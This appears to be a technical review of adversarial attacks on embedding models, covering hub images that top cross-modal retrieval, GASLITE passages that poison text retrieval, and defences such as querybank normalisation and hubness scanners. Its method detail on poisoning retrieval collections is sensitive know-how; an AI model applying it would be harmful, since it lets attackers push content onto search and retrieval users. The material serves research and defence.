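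The altered image can be the top answer to thousands of queries because its average cosine with the captions is 0.392, while a photograph and its correct caption average only 0.311 in ImageBind. The altered image doesn't reach the captions' centroid, where it would score even higher. Two random captions have an average cosine of 0.219, so by the shared-point formula the centroid should have a cosine of about √0.219, or 0.47, with a typical caption. Zhang and colleagues measured 0.454. As in the CLIPMasterPrints experiments, the modality gap between pictures and captions helps the attacker by keeping the correct scores low.

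The formula also shows why 100 captions are enough. If captions have an average cosine of r with each other, the centroid of k of them has an average cosine with a new caption of

r / √(r + (1 − r)/k)

| Captions in the sample | Expected cosine with a new caption, r = 0.219 |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.22 |
| 10 | 0.40 |
| 100 | 0.46 |
| no limit | 0.47 |

Zhang and colleagues likewise found only marginal gains from larger samples. Raising the perturbation budget from 8 to 16 levels increased the share of captions for which the hub ranked first from 63% to 85%, but raising it further to 64 levels increased the share only to 92%.

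The hub is less universal than these figures suggest, because the captions used to build it and those used to test it came from the same collection. Hubs that Zhang and colleagues built from captions of video clips ranked first for 36% of the MS-COCO captions. The share was 11% for hubs built from descriptions of sounds and 5% for hubs built from text about bird species. Part of the direction that a hub exploits is therefore specific to the kind of query it was built from.

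Image-to-image search is also harder to attack. In a collection of 200 bird photographs, ImageBind ranked the hub first for only 5.5% of queries, but in the top ten for 88%. Zhang and colleagues suggest that embeddings of the same type of data lie closer together, so the right answer scores higher and a hub rarely beats it. The attack also doesn't transfer easily to an unfamiliar model. A hub built on three other models ranked first for 77% of captions on ImageBind, but one of the three was an OpenCLIP model whose image network ImageBind shares. On two less closely related models, such hubs ranked first for at most 0.2% of captions.

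### Correcting the scores

Search engineers already had ways of suppressing natural hubs. *Hubness Reduction with Dual Bank Sinkhorn Normalization for Cross-Modal Retrieval* (2025) divides these methods into centering, which removes the mean of the embeddings, and scaling, which adjusts each item's scores. It reports that scaling works better for matching pictures with text.

Zhang and colleagues tested a scaling method called querybank normalisation. The system keeps a bank of typical queries and records each item's similarities p₁, p₂ and so on with the bank queries closest to it. When the best match for a new query has also been a top result for a bank query, the system replaces its similarity s with

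exp(βs) / (exp(βp₁) + exp(βp₂) + …)

where β sets the strength of the correction. To keep a high score, the item has to be more similar to this query than it usually is to the queries it suits best.

The related method CSLS, which *MINER* (2026) describes, subtracts the item's average similarity with its closest queries. (It also subtracts a term for the query, but that term is the same for every item and doesn't change their order.) With invented numbers, the subtraction works like this:

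| Item | Similarity with the query | Average with its closest bank queries | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct picture | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.01 |
| Hub for all queries | 0.39 | 0.45 | −0.06 |
| Hub for one concept, rare in the bank | 0.45 | 0.25 | 0.20 |

The general hub drops below the correct picture because it matches many queries in the bank, but the narrow hub still ranks above it because few queries in the bank are on its subject. The narrow hub resembles a genuine item in this way, since a real picture of an elephant also matches queries about elephants and not much else.

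Zhang and colleagues made two kinds of narrow hub. For one, they took the centroid of all captions that contain a chosen word. For the other, they divided the 25,000 captions into 1,000 clusters by embedding and took the centroid of one cluster. The table gives the share of captions for which each hub ranked first, with and without querybank normalisation.

| Hub aimed at | Targets, uncorrected | Targets, corrected | Unrelated captions, uncorrected | Unrelated captions, corrected |
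|---|---|---|---|---|
| All captions | 85.1% | 0.0% | – | – |
| One word | 28.6% | 22.9% | 0.2% | 0.0% |
| One cluster | 100% | 95.3% | 8.6% | 0.1% |

In the last row, an uncorrected cluster hub ranks first for 8.6% of the captions outside its subject. That is more than 2,000 captions, while a cluster holds only about 25 on average. The correction removes nearly all of these outside matches but barely affects the matches within the target cluster. It cancels what the hub gains from the direction common to all captions, but not what it gains from the similarity of captions on one subject.

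The correction also takes a lot of computation. The bank has to represent what users will ask, and the system has to compare every new item with it. If the system does this only occasionally, a new hub goes uncorrected until the next update. With a faster version that uses only part of the bank, the general hub reached the top ten for 45% of captions, compared with 12% with the full version.

### Text search needs more than one passage

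An attacker can change a text only by swapping words, not by the tiny adjustments possible with an image's pixels. In *GASLITEing the Retrieval*, Ben-Tov and Sharif (2025) append a string of 100 tokens (words or pieces of words) to a message they want people to see, choosing the tokens to bring the whole passage's embedding close to the centroid of a sample of queries. Their attack, GASLITE, starts from ordinary text and runs for 100 steps. At each step, it uses gradients to estimate which swaps would help, tries up to 128 candidates at each of 20 positions, and keeps the best. It discards any token sequence that would change when the search system splits the passage's text into tokens again, a check that an earlier attack lacked.

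An attacker who can add several passages splits the sample queries into the same number of clusters and aims one passage at each cluster. Ben-Tov and Sharif tested this on a collection of 8.8 million web passages with real search queries. For the narrow test, they chose eight concepts, such as Harry Potter, mortgages and vaccines, made the passages from half the queries on each concept, and tested them on the other half. For the broad test, they used a sample of all queries. The table shows how often at least one attack passage reached the top ten for new queries. In the last column, "ideal points" are the exact cluster centroids, used directly as embeddings without finding text to match them.

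| Model | One concept, 1 passage | One concept, 10 passages | All queries, 100 passages | All queries, 100 ideal points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contriever* | 99.9% | 100% | 94% | 96% |
| Contriever-MS* | 99% | 99.9% | 54% | 62% |
| ANCE* | 29% | 61% | 13% | 39% |
| mMPNet* | 25% | 56% | 6% | 19% |
| Arctic | 51% | 79% | 19% | 81% |
| E5 | 43% | 70% | 10% | 47% |
| GTR-T5 | 17% | 45% | 3% | 11% |
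| MiniLM | 12% | 38% | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| aMPNet | 5% | 27% | 0.5% | 1.1% |

(Models with an asterisk rank by dot product, the others by cosine similarity.)

Ten passages make up about one millionth of this collection, but on six of the nine models they reached the top ten for most queries on a concept. In a separate test, Ben-Tov and Sharif used ten passages to advertise an invented phone brand, which then appeared in the top ten for 76% of new queries about buying a phone. The iPhone, whose keywords are in about 115,000 passages, had appeared for 78%.

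Covering all queries is much harder. A single passage had almost no success on most models, whereas a single photograph had come first for 85% of captions. E5's scores suggest why. Unrelated messages have an average cosine of 0.685 with E5's queries, so a passage at the centre would score roughly √0.685, or 0.83. The best genuine passages score higher, at 0.91 and 0.86, in two examples that Ben-Tov and Sharif print. Text search has no modality gap to lower the right answers' scores, and a collection of 8.8 million passages usually contains a good match.

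The ideal points help separate two reasons for failure. On MiniLM, even perfect placement reaches only 1.3% of queries, so better wording would barely help. On E5 and Arctic, the actual passages reach about a fifth as many queries as the centroids would, so the difficulty is largely in finding text that maps to the right points. For single concepts, the passages came much closer to the ideal. The ideal points aren't a strict upper limit, because the centroid maximises average similarity rather than the number of queries matched. Ben-Tov and Sharif note that their attack may happen to find something better.

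### Why models differ

The most vulnerable model, Contriever, ranks by dot product, which multiplies the cosine by the lengths of both embeddings. An attacker can therefore raise a passage's score by making its embedding longer, without moving it closer in direction to any query. GASLITE's passages for Contriever models had far longer embeddings than ordinary passages, so the 94% in the table is weak evidence about how Contriever arranges its queries. A filter that rejects unusually long embeddings stopped the attack on Contriever-MS, and a version adapted to evade the filter reached the top ten for only 9.6% of concept queries.

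Among the models that use cosine similarity, Ben-Tov and Sharif found that those with higher similarity between random texts were easier to attack. This is expected from the geometry, but they compared few models and leave open whether anisotropy is the cause. As a rough second measure, their scores for unrelated messages average 0.69 for E5, 0.40 for GTR-T5, 0.17 for Arctic, 0.02 for MiniLM and 0.00 for aMPNet. This order matches the models' vulnerability except for Arctic, which is the easiest of the five to attack. This may be because Arctic's queries resemble each other more than they resemble passages. A hub depends on the similarity among queries, which these scores don't measure.

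The attack also needed more passages when the queries were more varied in subject, as one would expect if varied queries have a lower average cosine similarity with each other.

### Finding hubs by counting

A hub must appear in many results to be useful to an attacker, so a defender can look for items that appear unusually often. *Adversarial Hubness Detector* (Habler, Narajala and colleagues, 2026) describes a scanner that runs 10,000 sample queries against a collection and counts how often each item is among the 20 nearest, giving more weight to higher ranks. It then measures how far each count is above the median, in units of the typical deviation from the median. Using the median keeps a few extreme hubs from distorting the scale.

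A second measure shows how widely an item's queries are spread over different topics, from 0 for a single topic to 1 for an even spread. Hubs aimed at all queries scored 0.92, and hubs aimed at one subject scored 0.06. The scanner also adds a little noise to the queries to check whether an item keeps its rankings, and looks for near-duplicates.

Habler and colleagues planted ten general hubs in each of two picture collections of about 5,000 items. They set an alert budget, the share of items that a person will review. With a budget of 0.2%, or ten items, the scanner found nine of the ten hubs, and with 0.4% it found all ten. On one of the picture collections, counting alone found eight hubs within the 0.2% budget, and adding the topic measure raised that to nine. In a collection of financial texts with five hubs, the hubs had the five highest scores.

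A scanner can miss narrow hubs when general hubs score higher. When the team planted ten narrow hubs alongside 15 harmless general ones, none of the narrow hubs ranked among the ten highest scores. The scanner found all ten narrow hubs when it used only queries from the targeted subject, but a defender has to know or guess which subject to check.

To estimate false alarms, Habler and colleagues scanned a million ordinary web passages. The 99th percentile of the scores was 2.3 and the 99.9th was 5.0, while planted hubs had scored 13 to 17 in much smaller test collections. These scores may not be comparable, because collection size affects how often each item is retrieved. If the large scan also used 10,000 queries with 20 results each, it returned only 200,000 results, so at least 80% of the passages were never retrieved. The same number of results from a collection of 5,000 items would average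 40 per item. Planting hubs in the large collection would show whether they still score far above ordinary passages.

A high count shows that an item is close to many queries, and it suggests that few stored items lie near it. Each query has only 20 places, and real items packed around a hub would be about as similar to the same queries, so they would take many of those places. The scanner's limits fit this reasoning. It separated hubs from clean items perfectly when hubs made up 2% of a collection or less. At 30%, the hubs themselves became part of the normal range, and the chance that a hub outscored a clean item fell to 82% on average.

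One item can be the top answer to many queries even when their meanings differ. The average cosine between ImageBind's caption embeddings is 0.219, which corresponds to an angle of 77 degrees, and retrieval still distinguishes the captions when a hub is present. The correct photograph was in the top ten for 81.0% of captions before Zhang and colleagues inserted a hub, and for 79.8% afterwards. The hub scores well with nearly every caption because the caption embeddings all point slightly in the same direction, but the photographs ranked below it keep their order.

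## Do these inputs land among real examples or in empty parts of the space?

An altered image that copies the embedding of one real image lands among real examples. An image that matches several classes usually has to land between those classes, where there may be no real examples. If the classes are loose enough, though, it can match several and still look like an ordinary member of one.

### Three tests

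Researchers examine a point's surroundings in three main ways. They measure the distance to the nearest real embeddings, count the classes among those neighbours, or fit a density model to each class and compute how likely the point is under it. A common density model is a bell curve in many dimensions, centred on the class average μ. The likelihood falls as the Mahalanobis distance D grows:

D² = (x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ)

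The matrix Σ describes how much the class varies in each direction. A point 5 units from the centre is ordinary in a direction where the class typically varies by 5 units, but very unusual in a direction where it varies by half a unit.

Take the earlier example of two people, A and B, whose tight clusters lie at right angles, with the same 69-degree limit for a match. If every photograph is exactly 10 degrees from its person's centre, each in an unrelated direction, the tests give these results:

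| Embedding | Matches | Nearest real photograph | Ten nearest neighbours | Angle from the nearest centre |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary photograph of A | A | 14° | all A | 10° |
| Exact copy of a photograph of B | B | 0° | all B | 10° |
| Halfway point | A and B | 46° | a mix of A and B | 45° |

The halfway point has no real examples nearby, but the classes of its ten nearest embeddings wouldn't show this on their own, because the search returns ten embeddings however far away they are. If photographs of A and B really were mixed together in the space, the search would return the same mix of classes, but at short distances.

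### Copying one real image

Sabour, Cao and colleagues (2016), in *Adversarial Manipulation of Deep Representations*, applied such tests to what they called feature adversaries. They took pairs of unrelated photographs, a source and a guide, and changed the source by at most 10 brightness levels out of 255 to bring its embedding as close as possible to the guide's. On CaffeNet, an image classifier, this reduced the distance between the two embeddings to an average of 12% of the original. CaffeNet gave 95 of 100 altered images the guide's label, although the attack never used labels.

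The researchers then compared the three nearest neighbours of each altered image with those of its guide. Across six networks, all three matched in 71–91% of cases, and at least two matched in 95–100%.

The density test used a bell curve fitted to 15 of the guide's 20 nearest neighbours and centred on the guide. The altered images were about as likely under this model as real images from the same neighbourhood. Centring the curve on the guide favours any point close to it, so this result is weaker evidence than it seems. But a separate test, which compares the directions from a point to its neighbours, gave the same result.

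An attacker can copy an embedding even if training has not crowded the classes together. When Sabour and colleagues gave CaffeNet random weights, the attack left 12% or 26% of the original distance to the guide image's embedding, depending on how they drew the weights. Part of the weakness therefore seems to come from the network's structure. The attack was less reliable on handwritten digits and low-resolution images, where it sometimes needed changes so large that traces of the guide became visible.

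Neighbour tests can also serve as a defence. *Deep k-Nearest Neighbors* (2018) describes a classifier that checks the classes of an input's neighbours at several layers of the network. Feature adversaries aimed at this classifier still succeeded on 19.6% of handwritten digits and 70.0% of house numbers, with larger perturbation limits than Sabour and colleagues used.

### Attacks on labels

Images altered only to get a wrong label don't always land among real examples. Sabour and colleagues found that such images were not close to their nearest neighbours and fitted the local density model badly. But *On the Robustness of Neural Collapse and the Neural Collapse of Robustness* (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) reports that targeted attacks moved embeddings almost exactly to the average of the target class in networks trained until each class's embeddings had shrunk almost to a point.

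The attacks differ in where they stop. The method Sabour and colleagues tested seeks the smallest change that produces the wrong label, so it can stop just across the class border. Su and colleagues' attack uses a fixed budget and keeps raising the target class's probability after the label has changed. *Examining the Proximity of Adversarial Examples to Class Manifolds in Deep Networks* (2022) found that when an attack limited the largest change to any pixel, nearly all of the altered images' neighbours in the later layers of some networks came from the wrong class. When the attack limited the total change instead, the images often kept more neighbours from the right class, even near the last hidden layer.

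*GeoDetect* (2026) reports that attacks on models like CLIP move embeddings in directions where those of ordinary images vary little. The ten directions in which ordinary images' embeddings vary most describe the attacked embeddings less well.

### What changes with several targets

A feature adversary copies the embedding of a real image. With several targets, the ideal point is usually not the embedding of any real image, and there may be no real images near it. The search through 2.8 million real photographs for faces that match two given people succeeded for at most 9% of pairs, which is direct evidence of this. The CLIPMasterPrints images also lay outside the region of ordinary pictures. Master faces may be a partial exception, because the search for them favours denser parts of the space.

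An attacker doesn't have to use the ideal point, however. Suppose that A's photographs now lie 40 degrees from A's centre, which makes them 54 degrees from one another. The stored embeddings of B, C and D are at right angles to A's centre and to each other, and the threshold is a cosine of 0.36. An attacker can give the altered image a cosine of exactly 0.36 with B, C and D and use the rest of its length to approach A:

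√(1 − 3 × 0.36²) ≈ 0.78

This puts the image 39 degrees from A's centre and 53 degrees from a typical photograph of A, so it matches all four people. Its distances are typical of a photograph of A, and its nearest neighbours are probably all photographs of A. A density model might still flag it as unusual if A's real photographs rarely vary in the directions of B, C and D.

With seven people, the same approach leaves the image 62 degrees from A's centre, well outside A's usual range. It is also harder to place an image among A's real photographs when they are tightly clustered. If they lie only 10 degrees from A's centre, even a point that matches just A and B has to be at least 21 degrees from that centre.

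A detector that works against one attack may fail against an attacker who knows about the detector. *A New Kind of Adversarial Example* (2026) studies images that have changed a great deal but keep their original label. A test based on Mahalanobis distance flagged all of them at first. When the attacker also minimised that distance, the images passed the test and the attack remained just as successful. The images passed a second test, fitted to different data, equally well. Where an attack image lands therefore depends partly on what the attacker optimised.

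### Different images with nearly the same features

An image's embedding can land among those of real examples even if the image doesn't look like them. *Approximate Feature Collisions in Neural Nets* (Li, Zhang and Malik, 2019) showed that whole families of images can have nearly the same features.

The cause is ReLU, a common step that replaces negative numbers with zero. Whether a unit computes −0.1 or −50, it passes on zero, and later layers can't recover the difference. An image can therefore reproduce a target's features at some layer by matching the units that are positive for the target and keeping the rest at or below zero.

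If the layer has d inputs and N₊ positive units, the matching inputs form a polytope (a flat-sided region) in a space of at least d − N₊ dimensions. Li and colleagues' digit classifier has 784 pixels and 256 units in its first hidden layer, so an input can change in at least 528 independent directions without changing any positive unit's value, within the limits set by the other units and the permitted brightness range.

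To find corners of such a region, the researchers pushed one inactive unit at a time as far below zero as they could. They then mixed five corner images in random proportions. In one test, the target was a 7 and the search started from a different digit. The network classified all 2,000 mixtures as 7 with a confidence of 1.0, although the corner images clearly weren't 7s.

VGG-16, a network trained on ImageNet, also gave all 2,000 mixtures the target's label in each test. The corners were 12–24% as far apart as two arbitrary photographs, but they differed mostly in fine detail that people hardly notice. Li and colleagues therefore repeated the search using only combinations of real image patches, which made the differences more visible. Starting from a picture of a church, they found a family of images that VGG-16 classified as a cleaver, with an average confidence of 0.80.

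The network has discarded information that would distinguish these images from the target, so no test on the later layers can recover it. Likewise, if an adversarial image produces an embedding that matches several people, and the network contains a ReLU layer with enough inactive units, many other images will produce that embedding too. But the colliding images are not real examples, so they don't show that real churches and cleavers have overlapping embeddings.

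Causes other than ReLU are also possible. *Intriguing Equivalence Structures of the Embedding Space of Vision Transformers* (2024) found that very different images can have almost identical embeddings in vision transformers. ImageBind put such images in the same class regardless of what they showed.

### Interference between features

Networks also compress the information they keep by storing more features than the embedding space has dimensions, which is called superposition. A "feature" here is a single property, such as having wheels, that the network represents as a direction in the space. With more features than dimensions, the directions can't all be at right angles, so activating one feature also slightly activates others. This is called interference.

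If feature i has strength aᵢ and direction vᵢ, of length 1, the network reads feature j as

aⱼ + Σ aᵢ(vⱼ · vᵢ)

where the sum runs over all the other features. Suppose 50 other features each have a cosine of 0.1 with feature j. An ordinary image that activates three of them at a strength of 0.2 adds only 0.06 to the reading. An attacker who activates all 50 at that strength adds 1.0, as much as feature j would at full strength.

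*Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) found that small networks became more vulnerable as they stored more features per dimension, but hesitated to say how much this matters in practice. Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, worked out which input changes exploit the interference. In their linear model, a matrix W turns the input x into the embedding h = Wx, and class c gets the score w_c · h. The input change δ of a given length that raises class k most relative to class j is

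δ ∝ Wᵀ(w_k − w_j)

The change δ moves the embedding by Wδ, so it moves the score difference by (w_k − w_j) · Wδ, which equals δ · Wᵀ(w_k − w_j). For δ of a fixed length, this product is largest when δ points in the same direction as Wᵀ(w_k − w_j).

The effect on other classes depends on how their directions overlap with those of k and j. If the embedding moves along w_k − w_j, the score of any class l changes in proportion to w_l · (w_k − w_j). Suppose that in a two-dimensional embedding, the target's direction is 0 degrees, the original class's is 90 degrees and a third class's is −45 degrees. For every point that the target gains, the third class gains 1.41, so the third class may end up with the highest score. Stevinson and colleagues note that with many classes, a targeted attack must also raise the target's score above all the others, so further class boundaries may determine the best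 direction. An attack on a whole ranking must satisfy more inequalities, which QuadAttacK solves.

The account was tested on an artificial task in which each input contains evidence for several classes and the right answer is the class with the most. The networks had to represent the evidence in fewer dimensions than there were classes. Attacks found by ordinary gradient steps had an average cosine similarity of 0.92–0.97 with the predicted direction. When the embedding had as many dimensions as there were classes, none of 1,000 attempts succeeded, because any change that altered the network's answer also altered the right answer.

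That result doesn't apply to systems that match by threshold. Four people's embeddings can be at right angles, with no interference between them, and a single embedding can still match all four at a threshold of 0.36.

For a more realistic test, the researchers trained vision transformers on CIFAR-10 with embeddings of different sizes. They used only the class directions to predict an attack's side effects on the other classes, then compared the predictions with the actual effects.

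| Embedding dimensions | Accuracy on ordinary images | Average size of the cosine between class directions | Correlation of predicted and actual side effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 59% | 0.61 | 0.89 |
| 3 | 79% | 0.43 | 0.81 |
| 5 | 87% | 0.23 | 0.59 |
| 10 | 89% | 0.12 | 0.16 |

With ten dimensions, the average is close to 0.11, the value for the most even arrangement of ten classes. Interference then explains little about the attacks, although it explains them well when the embedding has few dimensions. The smallest embeddings also have the lowest accuracy, so real examples of different classes probably mix there. Stevinson and colleagues conclude that superposition is sufficient for adversarial vulnerability but not necessary. They expect attacks that exploit superposition to generally land away from real data, because natural images don't activate features in the required combinations.

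### How much do real classes overlap?

Yang, Miller and Kesidis (2025), in *Improving the Sensitivity of Backdoor Detectors via Class Subspace Orthogonalization*, measured the similarity of features between CIFAR-10 classes. Across eight sets of networks, the average cosine similarity was 0.24–0.39 for images of different classes and 0.50–0.77 for images of the same class. They consider the similarity between classes significant and unsurprising, since dogs, cats, horses and frogs all have eyes and legs.

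The figures come from networks with planted backdoors. They count negative cosines as zero and give more weight to features that identify one class, so they aren't ordinary cosines between whole embeddings. An average also can't show whether examples from different classes mix, because a direction common to all classes would raise it even if each class formed a separate cluster. These networks still classified about 90–93% of ordinary test images correctly.

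*Nearest Neighbor Projection Removal Adversarial Training* (Singh, Subramanyam and colleagues, 2025) offers neighbour counts as evidence that classes are entangled. On a map of handwritten digits, the neighbours of a 5 are mostly 8s. But the counts include only neighbours from other classes, found after reducing the features to two dimensions. They show which other class is closest, not whether 5s and 8s are mixed.

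Images of different classes are well separated in pixel space. *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (2020) measured the distance between two such images as the largest difference in any pixel value. Apart from a few faulty examples, even the closest pairs were 3 to 7 times as far apart as the usual perturbation budget. *How to compare adversarial robustness of classifiers from a global perspective* (2020) found a smallest distance of 0.27 of the brightness range in a sample of 10,000 CIFAR-10 images. An image halfway between that pair would differ from each by about 0.135, more than four times the common budget of 8 levels out of 255, or 0.031.

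In principle, a classifier could therefore correctly label every point within the usual perturbation budget of these images. If the embeddings of different classes overlap, the network has introduced that overlap. But separation in pixel space doesn't make the right classifier easy to learn. *Adversarial Feature Alignment* (2024) points out that this separation describes only the immediate surroundings of each example, and that two images of the same class can still be far apart.

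### Does adversarial training remove the overlap?

Adversarial training teaches a network to label altered images correctly. It could do this by shrinking the regions that classes share, or by making those regions harder to reach with a small change to the input. The evidence on class centres favours the second explanation.

Su and colleagues found that adversarially trained networks still approach neural collapse. For both clean and attacked training images, the class centres take the same even arrangement as after ordinary training, but the examples scatter more widely around them. The angles between the centres hardly change, so one point could still match four of ten classes at a threshold of 0.36. However, attacked training images now stay near their own class's centre instead of jumping to another, as they do after ordinary training.

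Other studies do find that adversarially trained networks have less of a different kind of overlap, between features. Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, trained small networks to store 100 features in 20 dimensions. In the networks they compared, average interference between features was about twice as high in the ordinary network as in the adversarially trained one. Superposition can't be measured directly in a full-sized network, so as a proxy they measured how accurately a second network could rebuild ResNet-18's embeddings from a few active features. The rebuilding was more accurate for robust networks, as expected if they had less superposition.

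In *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training*, Wei, Guo and Wang (2025) found that classes share features more in robust networks. For each class, they recorded how much each feature contributed to the class's score, then summed the positive cosine similarities between these contribution vectors over all pairs of classes. The table shows the results for CIFAR-10 with a perturbation budget of 8/255.

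| Stage of adversarial training | Total similarity between classes | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| After 10 rounds | 16.7 | 36.9% |
| Most robust point | 25.6 | 47.8% |
| End of training | 9.0 | 42.5% |

The total covers 90 ordered pairs, so the average similarity rose to 0.28 before falling to 0.10. Ordinary networks also scored well below the most robust ones, although the researchers used clean images for the ordinary networks and attacked images for the robust ones. Wei and colleagues argue that shared features help because they rule out other classes. For example, wheels distinguish cars and trucks from frogs, even though they can't distinguish a car from a truck.

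These findings are compatible if adversarial training removes accidental overlap between unrelated features but keeps, or adds, features that related classes really share. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) notes that studies of adversarial training use different measures and find different trends, and that it is unresolved whether a network of fixed size can reduce overlap and become more robust without losing accuracy.

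Singh and colleagues tried to reduce the overlap directly and report robustness competitive with leading methods. But as written, their formula for removing a rival class's influence only multiplies the network's output by a number. This changes the output's length but not its direction, unless the number is negative. The result is therefore weak evidence that removing overlap makes a network more robust.

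A network's accuracy under attack can't replace measuring its embedding space. *Representational Geometry as a Diagnostic for Adversarial Robustness* (Ismalej, 2026) compared three kinds of adversarial training on handwritten digits and found that accuracy under attack and the stability of the embeddings could rank them in opposite orders. To test whether adversarial training shrinks the regions that classes share or only makes them harder to reach with an image, researchers could search an ordinary and an adversarially trained network for points that match several classes, then try to produce images for those points. If training only made the regions harder to reach, the points in the adversarially trained network would match as many classes as those in the ordinary one, but the images would match fewer.
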